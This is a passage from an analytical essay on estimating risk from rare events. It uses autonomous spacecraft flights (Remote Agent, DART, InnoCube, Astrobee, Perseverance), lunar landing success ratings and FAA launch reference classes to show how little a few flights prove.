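For very small risks, the chance that a calculation is wrong can matter more than its result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a simulation gives a failure probability of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is wrong in a way that makes the true probability one in a thousand. The overall probability is

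0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. The possibility of error accounts for about 91% of this. Another 100 million runs would make the first term more precise but would not change the second.

| Chance that the simulation is wrong | True risk if it is wrong | Overall risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
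| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 101 |

The result depends heavily on two figures that evaluators can only guess at. Ord and colleagues offer some evidence on how common mistakes are. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most of these mistakes would not change a risk a thousandfold, so the figures do not directly support the 1% in the example, but they make it hard to defend a chance of error as low as one in a million.

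Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a wrong calculation. In the reservoir tests, the theory includes the physics of runoff, the model includes the assumption about forecast skill, and the calculation is the code. If each has a 99% chance of being good enough, there is about a 97% chance that all three are.

Ord and colleagues argue that an error in a tiny risk estimate can hide a much higher risk, but can overstate the risk only slightly. If the estimate is one in a million, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a million, but it can be higher by far more. For ordinary probabilities, they accept that an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

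The argument therefore has little effect on many of the numbers a flood agency uses. If a simulation shows that a system misses 10% of 200-year floods, a 1% chance that the true figure is 90% raises the overall estimate only to 10.8%. The agency is in greater danger from an error that changes which option looks best, as the choice of storm did at Lake Mendocino.

Independent evidence can reduce the chance of error but never eliminate it. If a second simulation agrees and has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000, and the overall risk in the example falls to about 1.1 in a million. If the two share half of their possible errors, the overall risk is still about 6 in a million. Learned weather models often share a source of error. For example, those used by Paciorek and Cooley, Ashcroft and colleagues, and Hakim and Agrawal all learned from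 ERA5, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it appears.

Evaluators can also check a simulator against past events, but most of those are ordinary, and some faults appear only in extreme conditions. Ord and colleagues give the example of a search routine in Java's standard libraries. A bug in it went unnoticed through nine years of use because it affected only very large lists.

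## First flights of autonomous spacecraft control

A simulator can include only the faults and conditions that its builders thought of. A real flight also exposes a controller to ones they didn't anticipate, but space agencies often have only one flight to learn from. One success or failure barely narrows the range of possible success rates, so engineers can learn mostly from the details of what happened.

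### Getting more from one case

In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe two ways organisations can learn from rare events. They can study an event more closely, or simulate experience they never had, for example by asking how easily things might have gone differently. Neither method guarantees valid conclusions, or even agreement on what the event meant.

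Near misses are useful for both, but they are ambiguous. A spacecraft that narrowly avoids a collision may have been in serious danger, or its safeguards may have worked as planned. People also overlook unfamiliar kinds of near misses. According to Georgetown University, a study suggested that airlines learn from near misses that resemble past accidents but may fail to learn from those that don't.

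Evaluators also need to know which part of a spacecraft was being tested, because in most of the cases below the new software did only some of the work.

| Flight | What the new software did | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, 1999 | Planned activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults | Conventional software for steering the probe |
| DART, 2005 | Navigated to another satellite and manoeuvred near it | No help from the ground |
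| InnoCube, 2025 | Commanded the wheels that turn the satellite | Standard software for estimating its orientation |
| Astrobee, 2025 | Chose the force and torque to move a robot | Standard software for finding its position and driving its fans |
| Perseverance, 2025 | Chose a rover's route from Earth | Human reviewers, a simulator and the rover's own navigation |

### Remote Agent's deadlock

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent run the Deep Space 1 probe. Controllers gave it goals, and it worked out the steps. *Remote Agent Experiment*, the official validation report by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes a failure on the second day, when Remote Agent did not turn off the ion engine as its plan required. Two parts of the program running in parallel were each waiting for a signal from the other, which programmers call a deadlock. This could happen only if the two parts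 acted in a particular order within a very short time, and it had never happened in thousands of opportunities during ground tests.

Controllers stopped the experiment, though the probe was in no danger. SpaceDaily reported that the team was considering a second run on 21 May to complete the remaining objectives. The team went ahead with it, and in June JPL, which managed the mission, announced the result in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

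The objectives included handling faults that the team simulated in flight. According to McHale, writing for *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, Remote Agent correctly attributed a problem to a failed sensor rather than to the device the sensor was measuring. When a thruster appeared to be stuck off, Remote Agent switched to another set. But the team had chosen these faults in advance. The one serious unplanned fault was in Remote Agent's own code. Remote Agent did not diagnose it, and engineers on the ground had to find it.

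The deadlock also shows that a clean test record is weak evidence against a fault that depends on timing. If the ground tests had included 3,000 opportunities for the deadlock without one occurring, the chance of a deadlock could still, by the rule of three, have been as high as 0.1% each time. At that rate, a flight plan with 100 such opportunities would have had nearly a 10% chance of at least one deadlock. Even this estimate assumes that the timing was the same in flight as on the ground.

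A group at NASA's Ames Research Center, which had no contact with the engineers debugging the flight, found the deadlock with the help of a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events in a model of the software. Engineers could have used one on this code before launch, whereas even many additional ordinary tests might have missed the problem.

People still disagreed about what the flight meant. Garret (2012), in the talk *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called it "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster". By then, no other interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control.

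### DART's collision with its target

NASA built the 2005 DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) spacecraft to approach MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite, without help from the ground. DART was unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name. According to FlightGlobal, it was supposed to come within 5 metres and hold its position. SpaceNews reported that the $110 million mission should have lasted 24 hours, but DART hit MUBLCOM after less than 11.

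A chain of errors led to the collision. DART's computer compared its estimate of the craft's position and speed with measurements, and reset the estimate when the two differed too much. Each reset used a speed from a faulty satellite-navigation receiver, so the estimate drifted and the computer reset it again. The thrusters kept firing in response to the wrong figures and used up the nitrogen propellant, according to SpaceWar's *Lots Of Little Errors Caused DART Spacecraft Mishap*. According to *NASA Releases Summary of DART Mission Mishap*, the error was able to continue because of a setting that determined how much weight the computer gave to estimates and measurements.

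By the time DART was close to MUBLCOM, DART's computer had calculated that the spacecraft was backing away. The Jerusalem Post's *Spacecraft crashed into rendezvous satellite* quotes NASA's finding that this error kept DART from taking effective action to avoid the collision. A safeguard gives little protection if it uses the same wrong data as the main controller.

NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* says that the first eight hours went as planned, although ground staff noticed navigation anomalies. It also traces part of the problem to preflight testing, in which the simulated receiver measured speed perfectly. More runs with that simulator would not have revealed the effects of a biased receiver.

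Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told reporters that the collision would not have happened if any one of several causes had been absent. The mission's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether autonomous rendezvous can work. A success could have been just as misleading, because with a better weighting setting, DART might have completed its mission despite a faulty receiver and inadequate tests, and the next team might have copied both.

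*NASA Finally (Sort of) Releases DART Failure Report* (Cowing, 2006) quotes the investigators' finding that inexperienced designers had rejected expert advice because they thought following it was risky. This is plausible, but investigators who know that a mission failed will look for bad decisions, and successful teams may have made similar ones without being investigated. Outsiders can't check the investigators' full reasoning because NASA withheld the complete report under arms-export rules, according to *NASA Releases DART Accident Report Summary* (2006).

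### A learned controller on InnoCube

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite from two German universities. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe how a small neural network turned it to chosen orientations in late 2025, which they call the first success of its kind in orbit. The network sets the torque on three reaction wheels once a second. Speeding up a wheel turns the satellite in the opposite direction.

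The researchers trained the network entirely in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. A controller trained this way may rely on features of the simulator that the real satellite lacks, and so behave differently in orbit. This difference is called the simulation-to-reality gap. To prepare the network for it, the researchers varied the simulated satellite during training, for example by changing its resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis and adding noise to its sensors.

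The real satellite behaved in ways that had not been simulated. Some wheels took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. At low speeds, wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds, and a wheel's measured speed could jump when its actual speed had not changed.

Djebko and colleagues then compared seven manoeuvres in orbit with simulations of the same manoeuvres. In orbit, the satellite took an average of 66 seconds to settle (range 44 to 96), compared with 34 seconds in simulation (range 14 to 38). Once it had settled, its accuracy was similar in both. The controller therefore still worked outside the simulator, but the simulations underestimated the settling time by about half.

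The operators limited each unsupervised experiment to 15 minutes. A separate monitor would switch the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second or a wheel exceeded its speed limit. InnoCube could then tumble safely, because it has solar panels on all its long sides. A probe close to an asteroid could not rely on this fallback, since it might drift into the surface. The monitor never had to intervene, so the flights did not test whether it would act in time.

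### Seven out of seven

Djebko and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as successful if the error on each of the three axes stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds. The learned controller succeeded in all seven manoeuvres, and InnoCube's standard controller in three of seven.

Seven successes out of seven support only a success rate above 65%, at 95% confidence. To compare the controllers, suppose they were equally good and that the four failures could have fallen on any of the 14 manoeuvres. The chance that all four would fall on the standard controller is

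C(7,4) / C(14,4) = 35/1,001 ≈ 3.5%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

In a second test with six different manoeuvres, the learned controller succeeded in all six and the standard one in two. Across both tests, the learned controller succeeded in 13 out of 13 manoeuvres and the standard one in five out of 13, with a p-value of about 0.002. But the p-value is calculated as if every manoeuvre were independent, and each controller flew only two sessions. The standard controller's sessions began 40 minutes apart on the same evening, so a temporary problem with the wheels could have affected both. If each session counts as one trial, the learned controller would have the best two of the four sessions by chance one time in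 six.

The telemetry also shows that one of the seven manoeuvres nearly failed. It took 96 seconds to settle, the longest of the seven, and the next manoeuvre began 24 seconds later. If settling had taken ten seconds longer, the satellite would not have held its position for the required 15 seconds. The score would then have been six out of seven, and the p-value for the first test would have been about 0.27. On another day, an unresponsive wheel had delayed settling until 132 seconds, which would have been too late in this test.

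The standard controller was also at a disadvantage because its designers had not tuned it for precision. Their strictest requirement was to point the satellite to within 17 degrees. Djebko and colleagues therefore present the controller's results as context, not as a direct comparison.

The published settings suggest why it missed the target. When the satellite is nearly still, the torque that the standard controller commands on one axis is roughly

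torque = k × θ/2,

where θ is the error in radians. For roll, k is about 0.0008 newton metres, and the smallest torque listed for the wheels is 0.000015. The commanded torque therefore becomes too small for the wheels once the roll error falls below about 2 degrees. On the other two axes, k is five times as large, and the corresponding error is about 0.4 degrees. This fits the results well. The largest average errors were in roll, and all seven manoeuvres passed when Djebko and colleagues relaxed the limit to 1.8 degrees. Engineers might have removed much of the difference between the controllers by raising one number.

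The 1-degree figure also depends on the satellite's estimate of its orientation. InnoCube has no star tracker, a camera that finds a craft's orientation from the stars, so the researchers relied on gyroscopes to measure how far it had turned. A gyroscope drift of 0.02 degrees a second, about what they allowed for on one axis in training, would add 2 degrees of error in 100 seconds without appearing in the results. The experiment tested how well the network controlled the estimated orientation, and a mission that has to point a telescope would also need to test the accuracy of the estimate.

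### A docking failure on the space station

Five months before InnoCube's first learned manoeuvre, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned controller on Astrobee, a 30 cm cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report that the experiment, named APIARY, included eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. The robot left its dock, turned, moved half a metre and tried to dock again.

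The first docking attempt failed. When the position error exceeded a set limit, the software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked even though the ground had lost its signal. Astrobee's fallback therefore had a real test in flight, unlike InnoCube's. But with only one success in two attempts, the true success rate for docking could be anywhere from about 3% to 97%.

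Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause. They suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its position, which standard software produces. If they are right, the failure is only weak evidence about the learned controller, but it also raises some doubt about the fallback, because the standard controller uses the same position estimates. The standard controller held the robot still this time, but a larger error could make both controllers move the robot incorrectly, much as bad navigation data undermined DART's ability to avoid a collision.

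Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) describe the same flight and the simulations behind it in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*. They trained the controller on gradually harder tasks, varying the robot's mass and destination. In simulation, it reached its target about 92% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a version trained without the gradual increase in difficulty. Reaching the target meant stopping within 10 cm and 20 degrees of it, a much looser standard than InnoCube's 1 degree.

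The learned controller was less accurate than the standard one in simulation and on the ground. It also did worse in flight, although Chapin and colleagues compared that flight with a simulated run of the standard controller. The flight showed that a learned controller could move the robot acceptably, but gave no reason to prefer it. The robot used fans to move through the station's air, so the flight provides little evidence about controlling thrusters in a vacuum.

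### A Mars route planned by Claude

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped plan. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude did work that human planners normally do. It studied orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and chose a series of waypoints.

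Engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. These variables describe the simulated rover on a planned route, so they are not 500,000 independent trials. The results also depend on how well the simulator represents the ground.

JPL says that the AI created the route without input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers reviewed the plan and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route more finely there.

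This correction may be more informative than the successful drives because it identifies a kind of place where a planner using only orbital images may need help. The drives don't show what would have happened without the change, because the rover never followed the original route. It might have crossed the corridor safely or got stuck, as the Spirit rover did in a sand trap in 2009.

Perseverance also has its own navigation system, which steers around obstacles between waypoints, so the drives tested a combination of Claude's plan, the engineers' checks and the rover's steering. Engineers could assess Claude's part separately by recording every change they make and simulating both the original and corrected routes. They could also ask other planners to judge the routes without telling them who made each one.

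Anthropic reports that engineers expect Claude to halve the time it takes to plan a route. Two drives are weak evidence for this estimate. But planning time is much easier to measure than safety, because every route provides a measurement, while serious accidents are rare.

### Three papers, two flights

Very little of the published evidence on learned spacecraft control comes from flights. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers and assigns each to one type of test.

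| Main type of test | Papers |
|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical test rig on the ground | 4 |
| Control hardware connected to a simulation | 5 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
| Simulation with randomised or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| Detailed simulation | 6 |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

The three papers on tests in orbit describe only two flights, because two of them cover the same Astrobee experiment. Counting papers would therefore overstate the number of flights. Chapin and colleagues report the failed docking, but Stewart and colleagues leave it out.

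A test on real hardware may not involve the learned controller at all. Lu and colleagues describe an attempt to fly a learned controller on OPS-SAT, a European satellite. Researchers tested the software connections and sent commands to the wheels, but the learned controller never steered the satellite. In another experiment, eight simulated spacecraft floated on cushions of air and followed paths that researchers had computed beforehand, so the learned system made no decisions during the test.

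Unpublished failures could further distort the published record. If five of ten experimental controllers failed and only the successful teams published, a reader would see five successes out of five. Nobody knows how often this happens with spacecraft. A public list of planned tests would let readers see which ones never had published results.

Lu and colleagues also want researchers to report how much authority the learned controller had, when operators intervened, and when a safety system took over. For Astrobee, this would mean reporting the learned controller's manoeuvres separately from the standard controller's rescue, and stating that a person started the successful docking attempt.

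## What success-or-failure ratings of space missions leave out

Space agencies and companies usually rate a flight as either a success or a failure, and analysts use these ratings to calculate success rates. Early in 2024, officials declared two Moon landings successful although both landers ended up in the wrong position. The two flights provide very different evidence about the software that controlled the descent.

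### SLIM lands on its nose

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched SLIM (Smart Lander for Investigating Moon) in September 2023. Earlier Moon landers had typically missed their targets by several kilometres or more, and JAXA wanted SLIM to land within 100 metres of its target. As SLIM descended, it photographed the surface. Its software found the craters in each picture, matched their pattern to a stored map to work out where the craft was, and recalculated the path to the target.

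*Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Results from the Moon Landing* (Sakai, 2024), the project manager's first report, states that SLIM matched images 14 times and got the right position every time. One correction changed the estimated altitude by about 1 km. At a height of 50 metres, SLIM was probably within 3 to 4 metres of its target. Then the nozzle broke off one of its two main engines, and total thrust fell to about 55%. The other engine could only just support the craft's weight. SLIM sank slowly while drifting sideways, touched down about 55 metres from the target and came to rest on its nose, with its solar panels facing away from the Sun. Controllers downloaded the landing data and switched the craft off after about two and a half hours to save the battery. It started up again eight days later, when sunlight reached the panels.

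On the night of the landing, Hitoshi Kuninaka, head of JAXA's space science institute, gave the landing 60 points out of 100, according to CNN's *Japan's lunar lander reaches the moon but is rapidly losing power*. The Japanese newspaper article *月面着陸成功も発電できず* reports that he meant a bare pass. Five days later, after the team had confirmed how accurate the landing was, Sakai gave the mission a "perfect score", according to Popular Science's *Japan's SLIM lunar lander stuck the landing*. The new data can explain only part of the 40-point difference, because Kuninaka had already thought that SLIM had almost certainly come within 100 metres of its target.

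JAXA also set its success criteria before the flight. *小型月着陸実証機（SLIM）の計画見直しについて* (Kuninaka and Sakai, 2018) set out three levels of success five years before launch, and JAXA's *SLIM Project Press Kit* gave an English version.

| Level | Main criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Land softly with a small, light craft and test image-based navigation in a real descent | Met on the night |
| Full | Land within 100 metres of the target | Met, at about 55 metres |
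| Extra | Keep working on the surface until sunset | Met, after an eight-day shutdown |

JAXA at first claimed only minimum success for its SLIM lunar lander. SpacePolicyOnline's *Japan's SLIM Lunar Lander Notches More Successes* (2024) describes how JAXA raised the rating to full success on 25 January, after confirming the landing accuracy. The final review in December, Sakai's *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Project review press briefing* (2024), marked all three success levels as achieved.

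### Odysseus tips over

Intuitive Machines landed Odysseus near the Moon's south pole on 22 February 2024. The lander needed laser rangefinders to measure its height, but before launch nobody had turned off the safety switch that disabled them. The Space Review's *The phases of lunar lander success, revisited* (2024) reports that the company discovered the problem the day before landing, when it turned the lasers on early because the orbit was unexpectedly elliptical. Otherwise, controllers would probably have discovered the problem about five minutes before touchdown.

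Engineers spent an hour and a half changing the software so that it could use a NASA laser instrument on the lander instead. Tim Crain, the company's chief technology officer, said such a change would normally take a month. But the engineers overlooked a marker that the navigation software used to identify valid readings. The software therefore did not use the NASA instrument's readings and navigated with only a camera and motion sensors, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA and IM Agree*.

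Odysseus came down about 1.5 km from its target, on higher ground than planned. Its software overestimated its height, so the lander hit the surface too fast, skidded, broke at least one leg and tipped over. SpaceNews reported that Steve Altemus, the chief executive, called the mission an "unqualified success" because the lander had touched down softly and safely and returned data to customers. NASA also called the mission a success and said it had data from all five of its active instruments. But the company's shares fell by nearly 35% on the Monday after the landing.

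### What one word discards

| | SLIM | Odysseus |
|---|---|---|
| Functions used in the descent | Image matching, obstacle detection and guidance | Camera and motion-sensor navigation, without laser altitude readings |
| Margin | 45 metres inside the distance limit, but sideways speed and tilt outside their limits | Descended at about three times the planned speed, with more force on the legs than their rating |
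| Human help | Staff checked the image matches but sent no corrections | Engineers changed the navigation software hours before landing |
| Luck | The engine broke while SLIM was hovering | An odd orbit exposed the disabled lasers |
| Main fault | Thruster commands combined with low fuel pressure | A switch left in the wrong position, then a missing marker in the software |

The people on the ground had different roles in the two landings. Tasker's *Landing on the Moon* describes how three SLIM team members compared each photograph with a computer-generated view of the place where the software had located the craft. They had to be quick, because SLIM would change course without their approval. They never needed to correct the software, so the flight is good evidence that the image matching could work alone. The Odysseus engineers did intervene, but their change did not affect the readings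 the software used. The landing was therefore a harder test of the camera-based navigation than anyone had planned, and Crain said it was the algorithm's first flight.

NASA gave credit for the rescue before it knew that it had failed. The agency rates the readiness of technologies from 1 to 9, and it had hoped the flight would raise the laser instrument to level 6, which means a prototype has been tested in realistic conditions. The day after the landing, NASA official Prasun Desai said the instrument had reached level 9 and was ready for operational use. The instrument had measured well, but five days later Crain revealed that the navigation software had never used its readings.

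SLIM's engine failure is also hard to classify as either hardware or software. Sakai's final review gives the most likely sequence. The pressure in SLIM's tanks fell as it used up propellant, and fell further when the small steering thrusters fired at the same moment as the main engines. One main engine failed to ignite, and propellant collected inside it for about a second. When the thrusters stopped, the pressure recovered, and all the propellant ignited at once and broke the nozzle. An analyst who recorded this as an engine failure would miss the role of the firing commands. Another team might then reuse the same commands with a similar fuel system.

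The timing of the failure mattered as much as the quality of the software. A craft whose thrust only equals its weight can't slow down, so SLIM would probably have crashed if it had lost the engine while descending fast. JAXA would then have had to record a failure, even though the navigation software would have been just as good. The timing wasn't entirely luck, because the pressure was lowest near the end of the flight, when the engines had done about 98% of their work.

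A success rating can hide faults that occurred during a mission. JPL's announcement that Remote Agent had met all its objectives, for example, did not mention the deadlock that had stopped the software's first run.

### A success rate for the wrong thing

Sakai's final review compares seven landers launched between December 2022 and May 2024 and marks four as successes: SLIM, Odysseus, India's Chandrayaan-3 and China's Chang'e 6. The resulting 57% success rate is a fair summary of how often a mission reached the surface in working order, but a poor estimate of how often landing software works.

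Two of the three failures happened before any landing software took over. Foust's *The phases of lunar lander success* describes how the American lander Peregrine began leaking propellant hours after launch and burned up in Earth's atmosphere. Russia's Luna-25 crashed during a manoeuvre two days before its planned landing. Without these two, four of five descents succeeded, or 80%. Only SLIM and Odysseus navigated their landings by matching images, and two successes in two attempts show only that the technique's success rate is above 22%, at 95% confidence.

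Pooling can make software look too good as well as too bad. Suppose two companies each fly ten landers.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to a fuel leak before the descent | 4 | 0 |
| Crashed because of the landing software | 0 | 4 |
| Landed after controllers corrected the software | 0 | 3 |
| Landed by the software alone | 6 | 3 |
| Mission success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Landings by the software alone, as a share of descents | 100% | 30% |

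Company A and Company B have the same mission success rate. But a customer who planned to put the software on a craft with a better fuel system would want Company A's. Company B's would be especially risky on a mission to a distant asteroid, where controllers could not step in.

### The case for a crude rating

The overall success rate is the right figure for a customer who wants to know the chance that a whole mission will succeed. If their instrument crashes into the Moon, it is lost whether the cause was a valve or a line of code, and knowing which subsystems worked until the crash would not help them much.

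The crude rating also allows comparison between missions with little in common. SLIM tested precision landing and Chang'e 6 brought back samples from the far side of the Moon, but both had to reach the surface in working order. That result is hard to misrepresent because outsiders can often check it from the lander's radio signal or from photographs taken in orbit.

But these advantages exist only if someone other than the operator defines success. Altemus judged Odysseus against two broad objectives, a soft, safe touchdown and the return of data. In The Space Review's *What makes a lunar landing mission "successful"?*, a commentator argues that a landing that breaks a leg is not soft, and accuses the company and NASA of skewing the criteria afterwards. If the lander had been required to stay upright, both Odysseus and SLIM would have failed.

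A mission's funders may also need more detail than a one-word rating. According to Foust, NASA had tied 10% of its $108 million award for Peregrine to meeting various mission criteria. Astrobotic, which built Peregrine, met some of them by switching on the instruments and flying stably in space, although the lander never reached the Moon. NASA also planned to put VIPER, a rover with an estimated cost of $433 million, on the company's next lander. Before doing so, it wanted to know the root cause of Peregrine's leak, which a rating of "failure" does not include.

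### Eight out of ten, twice

Graded scores can include more information than a yes or no, but they also make it easier for operators to rate their own missions generously. India's space agency called its Chandrayaan-2 mission a "98% success" even though the lander had crashed. Such a score has the same weakness as percent correct in Finley's tornado forecasts, because the easy parts outnumber the hard part that matters.

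The Japanese company ispace was more open than most. It published ten milestones before each of its first two landing attempts and kept to them afterwards. Its first lander completed eight before crashing in April 2023. Its second, Resilience, also completed eight before crashing in June 2025, according to the space news site Payload. Resilience missed only the soft landing and the release of a small rover. The company declared the mission a failure within hours (Michigan Public, 2025).

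Resilience scores 80% if every milestone counts equally, but 44% if the landing counts for half of the total and the other nine milestones share the rest equally. Facts about the flight can't determine which weighting is right.

The two identical scores also don't show whether ispace had fixed the problem, which is what an engineer would most want to know. The first lander's software rejected correct altitude readings, according to the newsletter Moon Monday, so that crash was clearly a failure of the decision software. On the second lander, Resilience, the laser rangefinder got valid readings late and the craft did not brake enough, according to the company statement in Spaceflight Now's *ispace's Resilience lander crash lands on the Moon*. That could be a sensor problem, since software can't brake a craft correctly without valid altitude readings. But Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft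 Has Crash-Landed on the Moon* reported that the lunar scientist Clive Neal suspected a system problem left over from the first attempt. If he was right, the second crash was evidence that the company had not learned enough from the first.

Intuitive Machines also made a second attempt in 2025. Its lander Athena descended autonomously to a flat-topped mountain about 100 miles from the moon's south pole, according to Michigan Public's *Intuitive Machines sends another probe to the moon* (2025). It tipped over, and Scientific American's *Athena Lunar Lander Declared Dead on the Moon* (2025) includes a photograph the lander took of its own legs pointing at the sky. Space Insider's *Intuitive Machines Lunar Lander Tips Over But Collects Data for NASA* reports that NASA officials this time acknowledged that the mission had not fully met its goals, while stressing the value of partial success.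 NASA had judged Odysseus more favorably after a similar result. The change may reflect how much data Athena's instruments returned, and it is not evidence that the landing software had got worse.

### Common scales

A shared scale would at least stop each operator from inventing its own. In 2024 the space consultant Bosquillon called for agreed international standards and proposed grades for Moon landings:

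- A: a soft landing with everything working
- B: a soft landing with some instrument problems
- C: a badly positioned landing with instruments partly working
- D: a normal descent that ends in a destructive crash
- F: no normal descent

SLIM and Odysseus both get a C, although SLIM missed its target by 55 metres and Odysseus by 1.5 km. Bosquillon suggests adding a measure of precision to the top three grades, which would distinguish the two landers. But the grades would still be a misleading guide to how well the software worked, because ispace's first lander gets a D for a crash that its software caused, while Peregrine gets an F for a leak that kept its landing software from ever running.

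An earlier attempt to put numbers on spacecraft autonomy came from NASA's Ames Research Center. Young, in *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*, proposed ten levels of autonomy, from a craft that carries out a fixed plan to a machine that explores for years in place of people. A separate measure, which Young called intelligence, was meant to capture how well a craft does its tasks in difficult conditions:

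intelligence = S × C / [(1 + R) × (1 + N)].

S is mission success, C is the complexity of the operation and its surroundings, R is the number of robots and other intelligent systems, and N is the number of crew. Dividing by R and N gives less credit to a craft that has more help, which is one of the things a simple rating leaves out.

However, because S multiplies everything else, a mission that fails completely gets an intelligence of zero, even if a fuel leak destroyed the craft before its software made a decision. C is also a product of several factors, including the numbers of sensors and controls, so a lander with twice as many sensors would count as twice as intelligent for the same landing. For an automated cargo lander, Young based S on the mass of the cargo, the length of the mission and the total change in speed, none of which measures the quality of a decision.

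Young recognised that these quantities would be difficult to calculate early in a project, so engineers could instead use their judgement to assign scores from 0 to 10. In Young's examples, a short crewed stay on the Moon needs an intelligence score of 3, and a trial of equipment for future exploration needs a 9. Young intended the method as a preliminary aid for deciding which technologies to fund. It may be useful for that, but its numbers don't measure how well any spacecraft performed.

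### Criteria fixed before flight

A better way to guard against generous self-grading is to fix the criteria before launch and score each function separately. JAXA did both for SLIM, which makes it a good test of this idea. Kuninaka and Sakai divided the three levels of success into eight targets, such as image-based navigation, the propulsion system and survival after landing. They also set deadlines, so the team had to judge minimum and full success about a month after the descent.

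The criteria did limit what JAXA claimed. On the night of the landing, it claimed only the minimum level of success, even though its managers were fairly sure the landing had been accurate. Outsiders could also apply the criteria. Two days later, Foust used them to conclude that SLIM had apparently met the minimum and that extra success looked doubtful. He was wrong about extra success, but only because the lander unexpectedly recovered. Nobody could have checked Altemus's "very high level" objectives in the same way, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a soft landing.

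The eight targets were scored less strictly. In January, Sakai listed the propulsion system and the shock absorber as still under investigation, and in December he marked both as achieved. The propulsion system passed because it had taken SLIM into lunar orbit and down to the surface, although it had lost nearly half its thrust on the way. The shock absorber passed because the team had developed and installed it, which doesn't show that it worked. The pass mark for each target left out the same kinds of detail as a rating of the whole mission.

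The wording of the criteria also left room for judgement. The 2018 version of full success required the spacecraft to operate normally up to the landing. A strict judge could have refused SLIM that rating, since part of an engine fell off 50 metres above the ground. The press kit may simply have summarised the criteria, but it required only the navigation system and guidance rules to operate normally, which would have changed the strict judge's verdict.

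Criteria written early can also miss functions that engineers add later. When JAXA redesigned SLIM, it adopted a two-step landing in which the craft would touch down on a rear leg and then tip forward onto its side, so that it would be stable on a slope. JAXA did not change the success criteria, so the mission could achieve extra success without demonstrating this landing. The engine failure prevented the manoeuvre, and Sakai's January report lists the two-step landing as the only planned landing technology that SLIM did not demonstrate.

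These problems are reasons to improve the method rather than abandon it. Teams could update the criteria whenever they change the design and publish each version. Someone outside the project could assign the scores. Each entry could include the measured result, its limit, and any human intervention or fault. "Not tested" could be a separate result from "failed". An overall verdict could still go at the top for customers who need one.

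Such a record would also let engineers calculate how much evidence a flight provides that each function works. If SLIM's 14 correct image matches were independent, they would support a success rate above 81%. But SLIM made two matches over each of seven areas, and counting each area as one trial lowers the figure to 65%. If a problem with the camera or the lighting would have affected every match, the whole flight counts as one trial and the figure falls to 5%. Results from other landers could raise the figure if their operators reported image matching separately from the outcome of the landing.

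## Evidence for an activity with no record

A new rocket has no success rate before its first launch, but the officials who license the launch still need to estimate the danger to people under its path. They can use the records of similar rockets, ask experts, or limit the first use so that a failure would do little harm. Operators of any new decision system have the same options.

### Borrowing a record from similar rockets

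A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate for a new one. Section 450.131 of the US federal launch rules requires one for new rockets. The estimate for a rocket with fewer than two flights must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances".

The rule doesn't define which circumstances count as similar. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, interprets this in a 2025 draft guide, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, by telling companies to compare the rocket's design, how thoroughly the developer removes faults before flying, and how the organisation manages safety. The guide defines a failure as an event that could endanger the public or that stops the rocket from completing a phase of flight, so a satellite that reaches orbit but never switches on does not count.

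One example in the guide uses the first two flights of new rockets from new operators. It splits the flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the rocket used a brand-new engine.

| Reference class | Flights | Failures | Failure rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new operators | 67 | 19 | 28% | 19–40% |
| "High" group | 14 | 10 | 71% | 45–88% |
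| "Medium" group | 27 | 4 | 15% | 6–32% |
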